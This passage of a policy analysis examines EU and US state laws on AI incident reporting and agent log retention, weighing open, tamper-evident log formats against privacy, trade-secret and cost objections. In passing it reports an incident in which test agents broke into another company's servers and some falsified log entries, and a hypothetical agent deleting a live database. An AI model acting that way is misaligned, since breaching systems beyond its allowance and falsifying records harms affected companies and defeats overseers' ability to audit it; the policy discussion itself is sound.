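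General-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, also fall outside Articles 12 and 19 because those articles apply to complete systems. A developer that only supplies a model to other companies doesn't have to log how they use it. If the developer builds its own hiring agent on the model, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to comply.

For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 separately requires developers to track, document and report serious incidents. A voluntary EU code of practice explains this duty in more detail. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes updates every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, a final report within 60 days after that, and documentation kept for at least five years. Under the code, the analysis of causes should describe the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs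 behind them, which is closer to what an investigator needs than anything in Article 12. However, act legal points out that companies still have to track this information before the harm occurs.

The AI Act does not apply to AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

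These exclusions might cover the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could argue that its test of an unreleased model was pre-market research, while a regulator could answer that the test stopped being purely internal when the agents reached another company's servers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that OpenAI did disclose the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Another developer might conclude that the exclusions apply and not disclose a similar incident.

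### What the AI Office can demand

The amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

The office also gained powers that METR and Redwood's researchers did not have in the Hugging Face investigation. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The office can order a company to explain its systems and to keep any data needed to assess whether it has complied with the Act. It can also appoint outside experts.

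A company does not have to answer a simple request for information, but it must answer a formal decision, and it risks a fine if that answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If it refuses to answer, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that would be up to €5 million a day.

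These powers are strong once the office knows what to ask for. But an order to retain data can only concern obligations under the Act, which do not yet include logging. Under another provision, the office may use the information only for the purposes of the Act, so an injured person probably could not obtain it for a private lawsuit.

### The standards that will fill in the details

The European standards bodies are preparing a standard to specify what Article 12 leaves open. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May. It incorporates parts of ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard, as requirements. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act, a division that follows a 1991 agreement to avoid duplicate work.

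Following either standard will be voluntary. But if the Commission accepts the European standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it will have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities will presume that its logs meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Most companies will probably follow it, since they would otherwise have to persuade a regulator that their own interpretation of Article 12 is good enough.

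The European draft has clauses on identifying which events to log, including hazards, substantial modifications and events that help the deployer monitor the system. None of its headings is about an open format, and the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 does not require one either. Unless the final texts differ, a regulator will be able to ask a company for its log documentation, but an injured person's expert will not be able to look it up.

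The European draft also has a clause on "log protection", which could cover evidence of tampering. The clauses on storage, retention and protection all begin on the same page, so they are unlikely to describe a detailed system of hashes and witnesses. The protection clause could also cover password controls, which would not stop the company itself from editing a log. CEN-CENELEC still has time to add a requirement for outside commitments before the logging duties apply.

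### Three state laws

The American laws focus on incidents at companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

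The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which by the law's definition involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk (unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour)

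The Hugging Face break-in does not fit the first three. It arguably fits the fourth because some agents falsified log entries, but someone would have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that the gap was a mistake.

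New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred. Illinois's SB 315 is the newest of the three laws. All three also require the largest developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework describing their safety practices. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, according to LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026).

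### The forensic gap

LaRoche argues that the state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could report an incident on time and no longer have the transcript by the time the state asks about it.

California's law requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law does not require the developer to attach a transcript or keep one. The report is also exempt from the state's public records law, so an injured person could not request it from the state.

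Under SB 53's one retention rule, a developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it must keep the redacted information for five years. The rule does not require developers to keep records of what a model did.

The law could also lead to better evidence indirectly. The largest developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If a developer promised in its framework to save every transcript connected with an incident, California could enforce the promise. But the developer decides whether to make that promise, and a cautious lawyer would advise against it.

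New York's legislature came closer to requiring evidence in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act. That version would have made large developers record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records until five years after the model left service. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that made it more like California's law. Even the original record-keeping rule covered tests rather than incidents, so it would not have addressed LaRoche's objection.

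Illinois's audits could help if auditors ask for incident records, but they happen only once a year. If a developer deletes transcripts after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in January will find none from a July incident unless someone saved them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and each of these depends on records the developer chooses to keep.

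### What could change

California passed two more bills on AI audits in August 2026, neither of which requires developers to undergo an audit. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists both as current law. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state approves independent auditors, using criteria it must set by May 2027. If someone sues an audited company over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the company's liability. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to join a public registry from 2029 and meet standards of independence and reporting.

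In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend by 16 November whether California should have mandatory independent verification, auditors inside AI companies and broader incident reports. The recommendations would be a good place to add a rule on evidence, because an auditor inside a company could see what its systems delete.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, defends California's general approach. It argues that companies should design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, while the government checks their claims. But it also says California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The argument for trusting companies depends on these checks, and a state can't verify an account of an incident if the underlying records are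 gone.

Congress may limit state AI laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports from every developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations. Companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and undergo an independent audit each year. The bill would override state laws on three functions but still let states regulate how companies deploy AI. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

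The distinction between development and deployment would affect which logs a state could require. A state could probably still require the hosting company to record what its agent did to customers' databases, but it might not be able to require the model's developer to keep records of an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Federal rules on incident evidence could fill that gap. If Congress blocked the state rules without adding its own, the developer would again decide which records to keep.

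| Law | Who has the duty | What they must keep | For how long | Format | Who can get access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 21 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs suited to the system's purpose | At least six months | The provider's choice | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) (same dates) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The automatic logs they control | At least six months | No rule | Supervising authorities |
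| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Documentation of serious incidents, but no continuous log | At least five years under the code | No rule for logs | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Information redacted from published safety documents, but no logs | Five years | No rule | The state receives a short incident report |
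| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | No specified incident evidence, according to LaRoche | No rule for incident evidence | No rule | The state receives an incident report |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | No specified incident evidence, according to LaRoche | No rule for incident evidence | No rule | The state receives an incident report; independent auditors review the largest developers |

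## What are the objections to requiring open logs, and can they be met?

None of these laws requires developers to keep logs in an open format, and opponents of such a rule have serious arguments. An open format would not make any log public, though people often worry that it would. The format of email has been public for decades, so anyone can write a program that reads email, but the program can't read someone's messages without access to their mailbox. Similarly, the customer who lost the order database would still need a legal right to the agent's transcript. The open format would let the customer's expert read the transcript once the customer had obtained it.

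### Privacy and the duty to erase

An agent that manages somebody's email reads messages about illnesses, debts and divorces, many of them from people who never chose to use the agent. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a complete log may contain the whole task, the model's reasoning, personal data that the agent retrieved and details of its access tokens, which makes the log a valuable target for attackers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that detailed logs can expose workers' actions to developers and auditors who don't need to see them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to erase it when they no longer need it. A log that nobody can alter seems to violate the erasure requirement.

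Under the GDPR, people cannot make a company erase data that it has a legal duty to keep or that someone needs for a legal claim. A clear duty to log would therefore remove some of the conflict between logging and the right to erasure. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that companies record too little partly because they can't tell what is lawful. A hospital needs its agent's tool calls and reasoning to detect attacks and billing errors, but those records also contain patients' health information. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and has ordered Drizly to delete data it no longer needed.

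Most sessions harm nobody, so a duty to keep some records doesn't justify keeping all of them for years. A better rule would keep records briefly by default and longer after an incident. The developer might delete each transcript after 90 days unless an affected person complained, a tool provider reported a loss or the developer's own staff found a problem. Any of these would put a hold on deleting that session, earlier sessions whose memories the agent used, and the model version. The person complaining should not have to prove anything to trigger the hold, which could end after a year if nobody had made a claim.

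An operator that handles a million sessions a day and keeps transcripts for 90 days holds 90 million that an intruder could steal. Keeping them for six months raises that to about 180 million. But a short retention period fails people who discover the harm late, such as job applicants who learn months afterwards that an agent rejected almost everyone their age. Legislators can set longer periods for decisions like these, but no technical measure removes the trade-off.

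### Erasing the key and keeping the commitment

Companies often keep copies of a log in backups or with an escrow agent, and deleting every copy is difficult. With key erasure, the software encrypts each session with its own random key. When the retention period ends, everyone who holds the key destroys it, and all the copies become unreadable at once. The commitment stays with the witness, so the rest of the log still passes its checks.

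Random keys also avoid a weakness in *Agent Flight Recorder*, where the company can recompute a deleted event key. Bindschaedler and colleagues advise destroying or replacing the batch key as well, but by their formula anyone with the master key can recompute the batch key too.

Privacy regulators have not fully accepted key erasure. France's regulator took the view in 2018 that deleting a key is not erasure, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of the Tension between the GDPR and Public* (2022). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. The guidelines are for blockchains, but the same problem affects any log that is hard to change. The EDPB treats encrypted personal data as still personal, because someone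 may have leaked the key or may one day break the encryption. It also counts a salted hash as personal data, although nobody should be able to link the hash to a person after the company destroys the salt.

The board is less concerned about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. Once the company has deleted the original data and the secret number used to make the commitment, the board considers the remaining commitment useless for identifying anyone. Ordinary salted hashes are not perfectly hiding, but other well-known schemes are. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the guidance still doesn't make clear when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. A cautious developer should therefore delete the encrypted text as well as the key, and rely on key erasure only for copies it cannot reach.

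A company can also keep personal data out of the permanent log from the start. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes software that records some fields of each action in full, records others in less detail, and omits the rest. When an agent sends an email, the log includes the number of attachments and the domain of the recipient's address, but not the text. Before removing anything, the software computes a hash of the complete original, so an auditor who later obtains the email can confirm that it is the same one.

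Logging a hash in place of the text works well for checking whether an agent is allowed to send email outside the company, but an investigator who needs the text has to find it elsewhere. The hash has no salt, so anyone who can guess every detail of a short message can confirm the guess. The customer's software computes the hash, so the log would be wrong if that software supplied a false one.

### Trade secrets and copied models

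Developers want to protect their system prompts, the design of their tools and, above all, their models' reasoning. A rival can train its own model on that reasoning, a practice called distillation, and may not need much of it. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere greatly improved an open model's performance in mathematics by training it on 1,000 carefully chosen examples that included reasoning written by a Google model. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, so the evidence from even one large incident could be worth copying.

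Courts already handle secrets of this kind with protective orders, which limit who may see evidence and what they may do with it. Under the strictest orders, only outside lawyers and approved experts can read the material, often on a computer with no network connection. An order for AI logs should also forbid anyone from training a model on them. It should cover experts' use of commercial AI models to search the logs, because the model's provider might keep the text.

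The law could set similar limits for people who have not yet sued:

| Reader | What the reader receives | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The format, session counts and commitments | None |
| Injured person | The session that affected them, without the system prompt, the reasoning or other people's data | A plausible claim |
| That person's lawyer and expert | The full session and any earlier sessions whose memories it used | A protective order or similar agreement |
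| Regulator | The same records, ordinary sessions for comparison, and access to the model | A formal request under its legal powers |

Separate keys for each record make these tiers practical, since the developer can release some keys and withhold others.

Secrecy rules might prevent a customer who found a dangerous fault in a transcript from warning other customers. The developer may also object to many of the experts who could read the transcript, because they work for AI companies or hope to. A judge should be able to release a finding about safety while keeping secret the transcript passages that support it.

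### Passwords and attack details

An intruder who stole an agent's log could get the password to every system the agent used, along with a description of how those systems work. The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack also contained commands that broke into real servers. Many companies are poorly prepared to protect such records. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents use a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite.

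An investigator needs to know which password the agent used but not the password itself. The recorder can replace the password with a label, such as "hosting key 14", before storing anything. Redaction rules sometimes fail. One of Oswal's early rules kept the identifier it was supposed to remove, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili had to withdraw one measurement of how well redaction worked because the test data was faulty. After a serious incident, a company should therefore replace every password the agent could have used, even if the log appears to contain none.

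Splitting the encryption key protects the rest of the log. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The software draws a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step, then gives one point on the line to each of three parties:

- The developer gets the height after one step, which is 10.
- An escrow agent gets the height after two steps, which is 13.
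- A regulator gets the height after three steps, which is 16.

Any two parties can draw the line and find where it starts. One party alone can't, because lines with any starting height could pass through its point. Real systems use very large numbers and a type of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

With this arrangement, an intruder has to break into two organisations to read the log. The developer also can't make the log unreadable by destroying its own share, because the escrow agent and the regulator can still combine theirs. At least two parties have to destroy their shares to erase the key permanently.

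Staff fighting an intrusion, as Hugging Face's were in July 2026, would find split keys too slow. The company running the agent should therefore keep an ordinary working copy of its recent logs for a few days, even though an intruder might steal it. Investigators can receive attack details immediately, but the details should not be published until the affected companies have fixed the flaws.

### Cost and small companies

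In 2026, OpenAI proposed that California require developers to monitor their most capable models during training and testing. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the staff, technology and committees needed to do this would burden small developers and create a "moat" around companies like OpenAI. OpenAI itself had warned Governor Newsom a year earlier about burdening smaller companies. ICLE cites research that found that about a third of the apps on Google Play disappeared because of the GDPR. The GDPR is far broader than a logging rule, so the comparison is probably extreme, but it shows that a privacy or record-keeping law can drive out small companies.

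Srikumar, of the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Nguyen, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026) that logging every step of every agent costs too much. They recommend monitoring an agent that checks loan applications more heavily than one that summarises meetings. Their cost argument is stronger against monitoring agents in real time than against storing logs. They report that Anthropic's real-time checks on model outputs once added more than 20% to the cost of running the model, although the company reduced this to about 1% by reserving the expensive check for suspicious cases. A rule that requires logs as evidence doesn't have to require real-time checks.

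A company with 1,000 sessions a day would pay about $11 a year to store the compressed text, by the estimate given earlier. The main burden on a small company is building the recorder, documenting the format and answering requests. Makers of agent software could do most of this once for all their customers by including a recorder that meets the rule.

Size thresholds can exempt small companies from some of the requirements. According to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, California's legislature raised the threshold for developers covered by SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million while debating the bill in 2025. But a company with ten employees can run an agent that deletes a hospital's records. It would make sense to exempt small companies from paying for escrow agents and outside audits, but not from keeping a basic log of any agent that can spend money or delete data. Small companies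 that run such agents would still face a real cost.

### Rules that freeze a format too early

A legally required format can outlive the technology it was designed for. NHTSA kept its five-second recording minimum for cars from 2006 until December 2024, and AI agents change much faster than cars. In October 2026, Zhao described logging standards as still changing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes a wider dilemma in which acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks.

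The law could require that an outsider be able to reconstruct a session from the log and the published documents, without specifying a format. A regulator could then approve any format that meets this requirement and review the list of approved formats every year. ICLE opposes prescriptive mandates but favours technical standards and common fields for incident reports.

Commitments can also remain valid when disclosure rules change. Oswal's software hashes the full original data, so a company can later disclose more or fewer fields without invalidating old entries. The developers added this feature to a log that was already in use, but they have tried it only with a small number of private customers.

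The flexible approach would require investigators to have software for several formats and would make developers harder to compare. It still seems better than requiring everyone to use a draft that its authors may abandon.

### The incentive to record less

A developer might respond to an open-log rule by recording less. Suppose a customer sues for $1 million and has a 60% chance of winning with the transcript but only 20% without it. The developer's expected loss is $600,000 if the transcript exists and $200,000 if it doesn't. A $100,000 fine for a missing log would still leave the developer $300,000 better off, on average, without one. If regulators noticed only half of all missing logs, the fine would have to exceed $800,000 to make keeping the log less expensive.

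A legal presumption would work better than a small fixed fine. If the court presumed that a missing log would have supported the customer, the customer's chance of winning without it might rise to 80%. Losing the log would then cost the developer $200,000 more than keeping it, and the penalty would grow with the size of the claim. Unlike the strongest sanctions under Rule 37(e), the presumption should not require proof that the developer meant to hide something. But it should apply only to records the law required, and the developer should be able to rebut it, for example by showing that it promptly reported a recorder failure.

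Regulators would also need to distinguish concealment from ordinary deletion. The law firm Jones Walker argues that a record can rightly be missing under a sensible retention policy, provided that the organisation can explain why. Software can help by logging the date and the retention rule it followed whenever it deletes a transcript.

Developers may also avoid writing candid reports after an incident if the reports could end up in court. In aviation, US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages but generally lets lawyers use the underlying facts. A law on AI incidents could similarly protect a developer's analysis of what went wrong while leaving the log available as evidence.

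No penalty can fully remove the incentive to keep reasoning out of the logs, because a developer could still choose a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

### Five rules applied to the same deletion

Suppose the hosting company's agent deletes the order database on 3 November. The list the agent read had "live" beside "orders". The agent also received a warning at 02:07, which the recorder failed to capture. On 10 December, the customer's lawyer asks the model's developer for the transcript. If the developer still has it, an employee removes "live" from it before handing it over.

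The developer normally deletes transcripts after 30 days. All the rules except "no rule" require it to keep them for six months.

| Rule | What the customer's expert receives | Does the expert discover the edit? | Transcripts in storage at a million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing, because the developer deleted the transcript on 3 December | There is nothing to edit | 30 million |
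| Retention only | The edited transcript in the developer's own format, probably after a lawsuit | No | 180 million |
| Open export on demand | The edited transcript in a readable format, within a fixed time | No | 180 million |
| Open format with outside commitments | The edited transcript in a readable format, and the hash that the witness stored that night | Yes | 180 million |
| Continuous deposit with a third party | The original transcript, once two holders combine their shares of the key | Yes, by comparing the copies | 180 million, plus an encrypted copy of each |

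Open export makes a transcript easier to read, which saves the expert weeks of argument about event codes, but it doesn't by itself help the expert detect a falsified one. For that, the expert would need another record to compare it with, such as the hosting company's copy of the list.

With outside commitments, the expert might recover the missing word. The expert could put "live" back beside "orders", recompute the hashes and compare the result with the hash the witness stored. A match would prove what the original contained. This works only because the edit was small and the developer supplied the correct salts. If the employee had destroyed the whole record, the expert could prove that it was missing but not what it contained.

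Publishing hashes of the log more often costs little extra. On the cheaper network that Bindschaedler and colleagues priced, publishing one every ten events instead of every 1,000 raises the cost from $0.23 to $23 per 100,000 events. For an agent that produces an event every second, this shortens the window for undetected editing from about 17 minutes to ten seconds.

None of the five rules recovers the warning from 02:07, because it never entered the log. The expert could find it only in the records of whichever system sent it.

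### What happened when regulators collected everything

The closest existing example of continuous deposit is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders and trades in US shares and options. In 2012, the SEC required stock exchanges to create it because combining their separate records was slow and prone to error. The exchanges reported that it was fully working in July 2024.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares the 2016 estimate of the audit trail's cost, $55.8 million a year, with a 2025 budget of more than $248 million. The budget was higher partly because trading produced far more data than the planned 58 billion records a day. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) gives a 2026 budget of roughly $156 million, after efforts to cut costs. AI use is growing quickly, so a central store of transcripts could also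 cost more than early estimates.

Privacy was the other main problem. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce objects to the government monitoring every investor's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing. In her *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns* (2026), she warns that an official could use the data against personal or political enemies. The SEC had already let the exchanges remove names, addresses and years of birth, so regulators have to look for identities in other systems. A central store of AI conversations would be far more intimate than a list of trades, and removing names would not help much when people describe their own lives in the text.

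SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, also criticises the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) for privacy risks and cost overruns in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, and calls for the SEC to pay for the system from its own budget. These criticisms apply mainly to a government store that regulators can search freely. An escrow agent that held encrypted transcripts and could not open them alone would be less dangerous, though it would still have to store and protect as much data.

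### Who supports which kind of rule?

The most widely supported approach is to keep tamper-evident logs and give only authorised people access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the international guidance on agents, recommends both, and Pirch and colleagues suggest similar protections. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for agents' records that includes rules on access and retention from the start. ICLE wants the government to define which records security requires, but prefers voluntary standards to mandates.

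OpenAI supports compulsory monitoring, but this does not mean it supports open logs, because a developer could monitor a model without keeping a log that outsiders can read. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring for serious incidents in which a model could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

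The evidence on what logs cost is much better than the evidence on how much they help. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched simulated logs for the safety check behind a harmful action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 results, one of them correct, while a search of structured fields returned only the correct one. This suggests that a clear format could save investigators a lot of time, but the researchers wrote the questions themselves and did not test investigators on real incidents.

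Zhao proposes a fuller test, which nobody has run yet. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then remove fields or whole records and sign the shortened log again. They would measure how often investigators reached the right verdict, how often they correctly judged the evidence inconclusive, how often they made a false accusation, and how long each check took. Repeating the test under each of the five rules would show how much each extra requirement helps investigators.
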